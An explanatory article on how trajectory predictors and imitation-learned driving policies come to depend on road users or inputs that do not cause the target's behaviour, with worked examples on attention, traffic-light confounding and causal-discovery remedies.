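# Spurious dependence on other road users in driving prediction models, and whether causal discovery can filter it out

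## How trajectory predictors use surrounding road users

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle will go over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it has to choose its own path before the others have finished theirs. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a perception module turns sensor readings into a list of road users and a map, a prediction module forecasts how each road user will move, and a planner treats the forecasts as constraints when it picks a safe path. Early predictors extrapolated speed and heading or chose from a hand-written list of manoeuvres, and captured little of how road users affect one another. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic have largely replaced them.

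A trajectory predictor learns from regularities in how road users move together, some of which don't come from one road user influencing another. It can therefore learn a spurious dependence, where its forecast for one car changes with the presence or motion of another car that has no effect on the first. One proposed remedy is causal discovery, which infers from data which road users influence which, so that the predictor can ignore those that don't affect the car it is forecasting.

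*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024), which builds a predictor on this idea, illustrates the danger with three cars at an intersection. Cars R and Y approach with closely matching motion, but then Y turns left across the path of B, a self-driving car. A predictor that relies on the similarity between R and Y forecasts that Y will keep moving like R, so B's planner treats the road as clear, and B and Y may collide. Suppose also that R is in the lane beside Y, and that Y's driver would have done the same if R had not been there.

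### The task and the recordings

The target agent is the road user whose future a predictor forecasts, and all other road users are surrounding agents. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as a set of past trajectories X and map information M. Each past trajectory is a series of positions at fixed intervals, usually with the road user's heading, velocity and type. Training brings the model's distribution over future trajectories as close as possible to the true distribution. A driver nearing a junction may go straight, turn or wait, so predictors output several candidate paths, most often six, and give each a probability.

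Three datasets recur in work on spurious dependence. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 104,000 20-second segments from six US cities, with ten readings a second. The segments come from a search of a much larger archive for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns. In the standard task, models predict the next 8 seconds from 1.1 seconds of history, and 46% of the dataset's scenes contain more than 32 agents. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019) is smaller, with 1,000 scenes, also 20 seconds long, and includes full camera, radar and lidar data. It was recorded in Boston and Singapore, which *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes as known for dense traffic. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun et al., 2019) covers roundabouts,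 merges and intersections, filmed with traffic cameras and with drones. The drone footage comes from the US, China, Germany and Bulgaria. Predictors usually get one second of history from this dataset and forecast the next three. Filming from above also captures road users that other vehicles would hide from a car's own sensors.

A car that will turn left in four seconds may not yet have slowed down or moved over, in which case its one-second track does not indicate the turn. The predictor can then get information about the turn only from the map and the surrounding agents.

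### From positions to paths

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) examines predictors that all have an encoder, an interactor and a decoder. One example is SIMPL, the open-source model on which Konstantinidis and colleagues based their experiments.

The encoder turns each agent's track into a list of numbers called a token, and does the same for each piece of the map. It describes each agent in its own frame of reference, centred on its last observed position, and separately records the distance and difference in heading between any two agents. At this stage, Y's token contains nothing about R. The interactor then mixes the tokens over several rounds of attention, so Y's token comes to include information about R, B and the lanes ahead. Finally, the decoder, a small network, converts Y's token into a handful of candidate paths, each with a confidence score.

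A recording of a scene contains only the future that happened, so SIMPL's training corrects only the candidate path closest to that future. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained a related model under the same rule and found that some of its other candidates were absurd, with both vehicles in one scene suddenly driving backwards.

### Attention, with one target and three neighbours

The exchange between agents follows a formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer network:

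$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. Each neighbour's score is the dot product of the target's query and the neighbour's key, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in the key, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the neighbours' values.

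In this example, Y is the target, and its neighbours are R, B and a parked car P. Y's query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so *d<sub>k</sub>* is 4 and its square root is 2. The numbers are made up. Each value is a single number for simplicity, and the sum leaves out Y's own token, which would normally also receive a weight.

| Neighbour | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
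| R | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 10 |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 4 |
| P | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0, or about 7.63. About two thirds of the weight falls on R, the car that moves like Y. The formula does not distinguish between a car that moves like Y and a car that influences Y. The weights depend on whichever queries and keys made the forecasts accurate in training.

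Removing the parked car, P, raises the weights of R and B to 0.731 and 0.269 and the output by a tenth to 8.39, although P had the smallest weight and a value of zero. Softmax can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero, so every neighbour reduces the weights of the others. Real predictors run several such operations in parallel and stack them in layers, so one road user can also affect another's token indirectly. After the first layer, B's token contains some information about R, which Y's token can pick up from B in the second layer.

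### How researchers score a forecast

The commonest score is the minimum average displacement error, minADE. For one target with true positions *z<sub>t</sub>* at *T* future steps and *K* candidate paths, it is

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat z_{t,k}-z_t\right\rVert_2$$

minADE is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all steps, for the candidate with the lowest average. Suppose a predictor gives Y two candidates over three steps. The first continues straight on, like R, and misses Y's true positions by 0, 2 and 7 metres, an average of 3. The second turns left a little late and misses by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, an average of 1. With both candidates allowed, minADE is 1 metre.

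The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) uses only the last step and is 1.5 metres in this example. The miss rate is the share of targets for which no candidate comes within a set distance of the true position. According to Yao, the Argoverse 2 benchmark sets that distance at 2 metres, so the example would not count as a miss. Waymo's benchmark sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and both widen with speed and with how far ahead the prediction is.

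All three scores ignore the probability the model gave each candidate. If the predictor gives the straight path 90% and the left turn 10%, minADE over the two candidates is still 1 metre, even though the forecast would mislead B's planner. (With *K* = 1, where only the most probable path counts, the error is 3 metres.) Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model outputs more candidates, whereas a score that penalises confident errors stops improving at three to six. Negative log-likelihood does use the probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the two paths were the only possible outcomes, it would be 2.30 for a model that gave the left turn 10% and 0.11 for one that gave it 90%. Real predictors spread a probability density around each path, and the score uses the density at the path actually taken.

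By these measures, surrounding agents are worth including. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple network on Waymo's data with different combinations of inputs. For vehicle predictions over eight seconds, adding interactions between agents cut minADE from 2.63 to 1.67 metres without a map, and from 1.54 to 1.36 metres with one. Much of the information that surrounding agents provide is therefore also available from the road layout. However, these figures are averages over many scenes, and a surrounding agent could still mislead the model in some of them.

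Benchmarks of this kind are also open-loop, meaning that they compare a forecast with a recording, so the forecast cannot affect what happens next. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, add that these benchmarks usually assume perfect perception, and that a better prediction score does not necessarily make the whole vehicle drive better.

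### One agent at a time, or all together

A marginal predictor forecasts each agent separately, so its paths may each be plausible but conflict with one another. Konstantinidis and colleagues show two cars predicted to cross an intersection at the same moment, a forecast that can make a planner brake hard unnecessarily. A joint predictor outputs whole scenes, in which each agent's first path belongs with the other agents' first paths, and so on. The Waymo dataset has a task of each kind. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the marginal task as predicting six paths per target and the joint task as predicting six joint futures for two interacting agents.

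Combining marginal forecasts quickly becomes unwieldy, because *K* candidates for each of *A* agents give *K<sup>A</sup>* combinations. Six candidates each make 36 combinations for two agents and about 1.7 million for eight. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) lists this growth among the main difficulties of joint prediction. Training for joint output does not necessarily improve the forecasts either. When Konstantinidis and colleagues changed only the training objective, the average error per scene rose from 0.978 to 1.026 metres, and it fell to 0.904 only with a more elaborate decoder.

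Marginal predictors take in the past motion of all road users but don't commit to what the others will do next. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes these predictors as in effect averaging over whatever the other agents might do. R's past motion reaches the forecast for Y in either design, so either can depend on R spuriously.

### Observing a car and removing it

When the light turns green, vehicles R and Y both pull away, so anyone who sees R move can infer that Y is probably moving too. But Y would still drive off if R's engine failed and R stayed put. The notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing R move from intervening to make it move. P(Y moves | R moves) is high, but P(Y moves | do(R moves)) is no higher than the probability that Y moves when someone holds R still. The light is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together without either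 affecting the other.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) follows Pearl in distinguishing interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention gives the expected effect of one variable on another in general. A counterfactual describes how the outcome of one particular situation would have differed if a single variable had been different and the rest the same. For example, whether Y would have turned left that day without R is a counterfactual question.

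Observational data are much easier to get, but a dependence found in them can be mistaken for influence. Ettinger and colleagues measured the "degree of influence" of one agent on another by how much a model's forecast for the second changes when the model is given the first agent's actual future. They reasoned that if two agents do not interact, knowing what one will do should not change the forecast for the other. The change was large for 73% of pairs in scenes selected for interaction and 48% of pairs in standard scenes, so the measure does reflect interaction to some degree. But the reasoning fails for R and Y at the light, because R's future reveals when the light changes, and that alone changes the forecast for Y.

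Defining an agent's influence by what changes when it is removed avoids the problem. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the agents in Waymo's scenes, and they call an agent non-causal if deleting it would leave the target's true path unchanged. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) measure the effect as the average point-by-point distance between the target's path in the full scene and its path with the agent removed. This distance is close to zero for a non-causal agent and clearly larger for a causal one. An indirect causal agent also has a clear effect, but only through another agent.

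At the intersection, R is non-causal for Y. B is causal if Y's driver waits for it to pass, because Y would turn sooner without B. If a pedestrian steps out in front of B and makes it brake, so that Y can turn first, the pedestrian is an indirect causal agent for Y, even if Y's driver never notices the pedestrian. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a queue of five cars in which the first car brakes and each car behind it brakes in turn, including the last.

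Removing agents one at a time can still give misleading results. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians standing side by side in front of a car. Removing either one doesn't change what the car does, because the other still blocks the road. Both would therefore count as non-causal, even though together they are the whole reason the car has stopped.

Nobody can run the same street scene twice, once with road user R and once without, so no recording shows the true effect of removing R. Researchers have to estimate that effect from human judgement or compute it in a simulator. Removing R from a predictor's input, however, is easy. If doing so changes the forecast for vehicle Y, but Y's driver would have turned left with or without R on the road, the predictor's dependence on R is spurious.

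## How a predictor comes to depend on a road user that has no influence

Training a trajectory predictor means repeatedly adjusting the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the gap between a forecast and the recorded path. After many adjustments, the model uses whatever inputs have reduced the loss on average. Because the loss compares only the forecast with the recorded path, using the motion of a surrounding agent that merely moves in step with the target can reduce it just as much as using the motion of one that makes the target brake.

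For negative log-likelihood there is an exact expression for how much an extra input can help. Let *F* be the target's future path, *N* a neighbour's track and *X* all the other inputs. The lowest average loss any model can reach with *X* alone is the conditional entropy *H*(*F* | *X*), which measures how uncertain *F* remains given *X*. Adding *N* lowers that minimum by the conditional mutual information:

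$$I(F;N\mid X)=H(F\mid X)-H(F\mid X,N)\;\ge\;0$$

The gain is zero only if *N* carries no information about *F* beyond what *X* contains. The formula has no term for whether *N* influences *F*. Displacement errors such as minADE have a different minimum, but an extra input cannot raise that minimum either.

### Common causes

Traffic jams and sharp bends can be confounders too, just like traffic lights. A jam ahead slows two adjacent lanes, so a car in one lane brakes at about the same time as a car in the other, though neither driver is reacting to the other. A sharp bend makes every driver slow down, so the speed of a car already in the bend roughly indicates how fast the next one will take it. In both cases, the neighbour's track contains information about the target's future even if the neighbour is non-causal.

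Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, draw this structure as a diagram in which a common cause points both to the scene features that a driving model uses and to the action it has to produce. One of their examples concerns road layout. If cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a model may learn to slow down for intersections as such. It could then slow at an empty intersection, or react late when a car brakes somewhere else. (Their remedy adapts back-door adjustment, which averages over the possible values of the common cause.)

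Information can also flow from the target to its neighbour. A driver behind car Y may slow down after seeing Y's indicator flash. A predictor that receives only positions, headings, velocities and types can't detect the indicator, but it can use the follower's change of speed as a hint that Y is about to turn.

### Two cars at one light

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for two cars, R and Y, waiting side by side at a light that is green half the time. Each car goes with probability 0.95 on green and 0.05 on red. Given the light's color, each goes independently of the other, so R has no influence on Y.

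A model that sees the light perfectly gives Y a probability of 0.95 on green, whatever R does. Suppose instead that the model's reading of the light is right only 80% of the time, and that it currently indicates green. Without R, the probability that Y goes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If R goes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the light really is green:

$$P(\text{green}\mid \text{reading green, R goes})=\frac{0.8\times0.95}{0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05}=0.987$$

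The forecast for Y becomes 0.987 × 0.95 + 0.013 × 0.05, or 0.94. If R does not move, the probability of green falls to 0.174 and the forecast for Y falls to 0.21.

The table gives the lowest average loss (negative log-likelihood) that a model can reach with different inputs.

| Inputs | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| Light reading, 80% right | 0.54 |
| R's movement | 0.31 |
| Light reading and R's movement | 0.30 |
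| True state of the light | 0.20 |
| True state of the light and R's movement | 0.20 |

R is a better indicator of the light than the model's own reading, which adds almost nothing once the model has R. Training on such scenes will therefore make the model depend strongly on R, even though R would add nothing if the model had the true state of the light.

Now suppose Y has its own green arrow while R faces a red light. The reading is green and R stays put, so the model predicts a 0.21 probability that Y will go, when the true probability is 0.95. A model without R would predict 0.77. Averaged over all possible readings and actions by R in scenes where the two lights differ, the loss is 1.66 with R and 0.54 without. The model that uses R still has the lower average loss overall until such scenes make up about 18% of the total.

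Including some of these scenes in training helps only partly. If the two lights differed in 10% of the training scenes, the best forecast from the same inputs would be 0.40, still far from 0.95. To do better, the model would need inputs showing which light governs which lane, and enough examples to learn that R's behaviour is of little use for the forecast when R and Y obey different lights.

Both halves of the example occur in real recordings. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.7% of the signal states in that dataset are missing or unknown, mainly because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach. Some of the recorded states are also wrong, as in one scene where the light is recorded as red while several vehicles cross the stop line at speed. Separate lights for separate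 lanes are common too. The paper describes a Waymo scene in which northbound and southbound cars turn left while all other traffic except right-turning cars stands still. A predictor that used a waiting car in the next lane to forecast one of those left turns would get it wrong.

Yan and colleagues filled the gaps by inferring the state of the lights from the traffic. For example, a car that approaches the stop line fast and without braking indicates green. In a simulated intersection, where the true state was available, their method was right more than 96% of the time. It has advantages over a predictor, because it uses the second after each moment as well as the second before, and it rules out combinations of green lights that would send cars into each other. It also leaves out right-turning vehicles, which may go on red at many intersections. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support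 Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) infers the signal state more simply, from whether the first car in a lane is standing still. A predictor that treats R as a stand-in for the light makes much the same inference.

Missing traffic-light data probably explains less of the dependence that Roelofs and colleagues measured. Their models received maps and traffic signals as inputs, and the researchers scored forecasts only for the recording car. The dataset's coverage is best for the traffic lights that apply to that car.

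### Redundant inputs and chance patterns

A model can also depend on R when R adds no information. Most training includes regularisation, which pushes weights to be small and keeps a model from fitting noise. A common form, ridge regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 1 on one input gives a penalty of 1 unit, while a weight of 0.5 on each of two identical inputs gives a total penalty of only 0.5. The penalty therefore favours spreading weight over similar inputs.

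R's behavior closely matches the light. With "green" and "goes" coded as 1 and "red" and "stops" as −1, the correlation between R and the light is 0.9. A linear model that has the true state of the light, fitted to unlimited data without a penalty, puts a weight of 0.9 on the light and 0 on R. With a ridge penalty of strength 0.1, the weights become 0.65 and 0.20. When the light is green, the model's implied probability that Y goes is then about 0.93 if R goes and 0.73 if R stops, although the true probability is 0.95 in both cases.

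Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Their data contain a core feature that determines the label, apart from noise, and a spurious feature that is correlated with the core feature but adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. They measure a model's reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. For a picture of a boat on blue water, this means replacing the boat with a truck and checking whether the water still moves the model's output towards "boat".

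The expected reliance is zero without regularisation and appears when a penalty is added. At the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on new data of the same kind, reliance still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes a model for the best benchmark score will therefore choose a setting with some spurious dependence. Bombari and Mondelli's proofs cover linear regression and a simple class of networks with random internal features. These networks behave like regularised linear models even without an added penalty. Trajectory predictors are far more complicated, so the proofs show how the dependence can arise but not how large it is in practice.

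When data are limited, a model can also learn dependences that exist only in the training set. Suppose a dataset contains ten examples of an unusual junction where drivers either turn or go straight, and each scene has 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no features, such as whether the third parked car faces north. If each feature is as random as a coin toss, the chance that at least one matches all ten outcomes is 62%. With 20 examples, it is 0.1%. Real scenes have many features that could match by chance. In Waymo's data, the one-second histories of 32 agents alone contain 704 position coordinates. Unusual manoeuvres are also scarce. Tang, Zhou and colleagues report that about three quarters of nuScenes scenes show straight driving. Roelofs and colleagues give overfitting of this kind, for instance to the number of parked cars in a distant car park, as one of four possible explanations for their models'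 sensitivity to deletions.

More data weakens chance patterns, but it doesn't remove the model's dependence on R at the light. A million recordings of R and Y obeying the same light would only strengthen the model's reliance on R's movement to predict Y's.

### What other drivers reveal about hidden road users

Drivers routinely treat other vehicles as evidence. If a car in the next lane brakes sharply for no visible reason, a careful driver suspects that a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, turned this inference into a method for self-driving cars. Their car cannot see the area in front of a neighbouring vehicle, but it can observe how that vehicle moves. Bayes' rule then updates the probability that a given spot in the hidden area is occupied:

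$$P(\text{occupied}\mid\text{action})=\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{occupied})\,P(\text{occupied})}{P(\text{action})}$$

To learn how drivers act when a spot is occupied, Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive a simulator for about an hour each. In half the runs, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The resulting maps of the hidden area were much closer to the truth than maps built from the car's own sensors, with an average mismatch score of 0.169 compared with 1.085.

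Afolabi and colleagues also tried the method on real video of crosswalks. Without information from the neighbouring vehicle, the pedestrian's true position had a probability of 0.064. This rose to 0.257 if the vehicle had stopped and to 0.080 if it was slowing down. But it fell to 0.002 if the vehicle was moving fast at a steady speed, so the method made the estimate worse in that case. They point out that a steady speed gives little information about hidden obstacles, and that such cases were rare in the data they selected.

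*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) combined evidence from several drivers at a real intersection in the INTERACTION dataset. In one scene, a car waiting to turn left blocks the self-driving car's view of oncoming traffic. The method infers that a vehicle is approaching while the turning car waits, and that there is a gap when it begins to turn. In another scene, four visible drivers have stopped for the same hidden car, and the method infers from their combined behaviour that the hidden area has a high probability of being occupied.

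The new method was right 72.2% of the time across the hidden parts of the map, compared with 68.2% for the 2017 method extended to several drivers. It did worse on spots that were occupied, at 66.0% compared with 83.4%, because the older method tended to classify hidden areas as occupied. A car at constant speed was again ambiguous, since its driver could be following traffic or have an open road. Later work such as *Social Occlusion Inference with Vectorized Representation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) applied Transformer networks to the task, but *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) still calls precise forecasts for hidden road users a significant challenge.

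A road user that has no influence on a car can still help predict what that car will do. Suppose a self-driving car is forecasting the motion of a visible car, Y. Y's driver can see a pedestrian whom the self-driving car cannot, and another car, R, has stopped in the next lane for that pedestrian. Y would stop with or without R, so R is non-causal, but R may be the predictor's only sign that Y is about to stop. If Y's driver cannot see the pedestrian either and brakes only because R did, R is causal, because Y would have carried on without it.

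### When a predictor should ignore a non-causal agent

Roelofs and colleagues define a model as robust if deleting non-causal agents does not change its output, and Ahmadi and colleagues also count reliance on such agents as a weakness. Deleting a non-causal agent leaves the target's true path unchanged, so it seems that an ideal forecast should not change either.

The ideal forecast for Y ignores R only if Y's path is independent of R's track given all the other inputs, and R's lack of influence doesn't guarantee that. In the traffic light example, with an 80% reliable reading of green and R moving off, the best forecast for Y is 0.94. Deleting R from the input lowers it to 0.77. A model whose forecast changes this way fails the definition of robustness, although no model with the same inputs can have a lower average loss on such scenes. A model that always ignores R passes, but its average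 loss is 0.54 instead of 0.30.

It does follow if the inputs include accurate measurements of everything that acts on both cars and everything about Y that R might be reacting to. R then adds no information, and any remaining dependence on it comes from regularisation or too little data. The deleted agent must also actually be non-causal. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect their labellers to trace chains of influence in ambiguous cases, so for a car at the back of a queue, only the car directly in front would need a causal label. The cars at the front of the queue can also help predict what that car will do.

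There is also an argument for ignoring R when the inputs are incomplete, because the link between R and Y may change after training. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the theory. If the inputs contain all the direct causes of an outcome, and the way those causes produce it stays fixed, then a model that uses only those causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the inputs may shift by any amount. A model that also uses non-causal inputs can still do better under mild shifts.

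Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, on both familiar and new populations. Adding features that are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, also improved accuracy on new populations.

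Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these datasets rarely put the causal models' advantage to the test. In the three they examined, many non-causal features kept a stable relationship with the outcome across populations, while several of the supposedly causal ones did not. They then generated data from a formula in which the strength of the non-causal link is a number *s*:

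$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

Here *x* is the causal feature and **r** contains the non-causal ones. With *s* = 1 in both training and testing, the model with all the features did better. When *s* changed to −1 in testing, the model with only *x* did better. If *x* and **r** are independent and training data are plentiful, the formula shows that the two models perform equally at *s* = ½, so ignoring the non-causal features helps once their link has lost more than half its strength.

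None of these tasks involves driving, but the same reasoning applies to R and Y. Two lanes that go straight will nearly always share a light, so R is worth using there if the model detects the light's state poorly. A left-turn lane with its own arrow is closer to the case of *s* = −1 whenever the lights differ. The best predictor would use R in the first situation and discount it in the second, which a blanket rule about non-causal agents doesn't allow.

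Discarding evidence is easier to justify when the self-driving car's planner sets the input itself. Some predictors take the car's planned path as an input and forecast how others will respond. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) simulates two cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away, with a human driver at 8 metres per second and a robot car at 5. The robot car then accelerates hard to go first. A forecast that treats this plan as an observation implies that the human always yields and that the cars never collide. When the plan was instead imposed on the robot car in simulation, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than forecast. In ordinary traffic, a driver who pulls out boldly has often seen the other car begin to give way, so pulling out is good evidence that the other car is yielding. It is no longer evidence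 of this when a planner decides to pull out regardless of what the other driver is doing.

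## Causal confusion in driving policies trained by imitation

Spurious dependence was a known problem in driving policies before anyone deleted cars from a prediction model's input. A driving policy chooses the car's own steering, throttle and brake, and the misleading input was the car's own state or recent motion. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning in which developers record what an expert driver observed and did, then train a network to produce the same action from the same observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that such a policy can rely on inputs that accompany the expert's action without causing it.

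### Why an extra input can make a policy worse

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from camera images. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network's images are the same, but with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so the first network can match the driver closely by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on fails to stop for a pedestrian. The second network's images don't show the light, so it has to use the pedestrian as the cue to brake.

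The brake light reduces the first network's training error, but it matches the right action only while the expert is driving. Once the network drives, its own actions determine the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of standard control tasks. In three Atari games, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. In Pong, the policy given the symbol predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the policy without it, but earned less reward when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past positions did better on held-out recordings than one without them, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). When the two policies drove, the one given past positions had about twice as many collisions, 6.49 compared with 3.38, and needed more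 than twice as many interventions.

### Searching for the right graph

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose begins with a list *G* of zeros and ones, one for each of the *n* inputs. A one means that the input is a cause of the expert's action. Each list is a small causal graph, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> of them. Instead of training a policy for every graph, they train a single network *f*:

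$$\pi_G(X)=f([X\odot G,\;G])$$

The product *X* ⊙ *G* sets the excluded inputs to zero. The network also receives *G*, so it can distinguish an excluded input from an included input whose value is zero. Training draws a new random *G* for each example, so the network learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs.

The recordings aren't enough to reliably identify the right graph, because a graph that includes the brake light fits them very well. The next step is therefore to collect new evidence, for example by sampling a graph, letting its policy drive for an episode and recording the total reward. After each episode, a linear regression estimates how much including each input adds to the reward, and inputs with higher estimates appear more often in later samples. After the last episode, the method selects the most probable graph.

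Suppose the only inputs are the pedestrian and the brake light, and the hypothetical average reward is 10 with the pedestrian alone, 4 with both, and 0 with the light alone or with neither. Graphs with the pedestrian average 7 and those without it average 0, so the pedestrian's weight is 7. Graphs with the light average 2 and those without it average 5, so the light's weight is −3. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

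The other way is to ask the expert. The researchers run a mixture of the candidate policies and ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. They then score each graph by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

Running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes on two simple tasks, driving a car up a hill (MountainCar) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). Rewards came close to those of a policy that had never received the previous action. Querying an expert also identified the true causes, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations that the policy reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to get similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

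The Atari games were harder because their inputs are pixels. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the policies then removed the harm from the printed symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries did not work. The search also requires each number to describe a separate feature of the scene. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs by rotating them, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They did not test the method on driving.

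In MountainCar, a standard test would not have identified the true causes of the expert's actions from recordings alone, which matters for any attempt to filter inputs by causal discovery. The test counts an input as a cause if it provides information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. The two true causes contained 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the misleading input contained 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes along with the misleading input. The true causes are the car's current position and speed, which follow exactly from its previous position, speed and action, so they add no new information even though the expert acts on them.

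### Inertia and copying

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar shortcut in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy receives a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the training data, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, for instance because it is waiting at a red light. The policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

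More training data sometimes made the problem worse. On empty roads in a new town with new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, while one trained on 100 hours completed only 55%. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. All the training data came from one town in four kinds of weather, so the additional hours contained much more waiting but little more variety. In the new town with familiar weather, however, the 100-hour policy did slightly better, completing 72% of trips compared with 66%.

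Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. The network then learns visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead, and depends less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, this raised the share of trips completed from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

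A policy that sees several past frames has an even easier shortcut. It can work out what the expert has just done and repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In a recording with ten readings a second, a driver might wait 30 seconds at a red light and then drive for 30 seconds. A policy that only repeats the previous action would be right at 599 of the 600 steps (99.8%), but it would never leave the light when driving on its own, because its one error is at the moment the driver sets off.

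Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from, and on Hopper its prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. Rewards tended to be lowest where this gap was largest. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

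Mistakes also affect the policy's later inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that brakes by mistake. Its previous action is now "brake", which in the training data almost always came before more braking, so it keeps braking. Other mistakes can take the car into situations that the expert never recorded, where further mistakes are more likely. If a cloned policy errs in a fraction *ε* of the expert's situations, the bound on its total errors over *T* decisions is *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*. If an expert labels the situations the policy reaches, the bound can be as low as *Tε*. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, these bounds are 10 errors and 0.1 errors.

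### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to withhold the misleading input some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), an imitation policy good enough to drive a real car, hid the car's own past motion at random during training, so that the policy also had to work without it. Outside driving, the technique had mixed results in tests. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than the graph search did. In the robot tasks of Wen and colleagues, it did worse than plain cloning in five of six cases. They note that the technique was meant for a misleading input contained in a single number, whereas in their tasks the policy has to infer the previous action from many numbers.

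*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that, on the nuPlan benchmark, a planner that used only the car's current position drove better in closed-loop tests than one that used more of the car's state. The paper's planner, PlanTF, therefore applies dropout to the car's state variables, which an attention layer combines. It performs about as well as planners that add elaborate hand-written rules.

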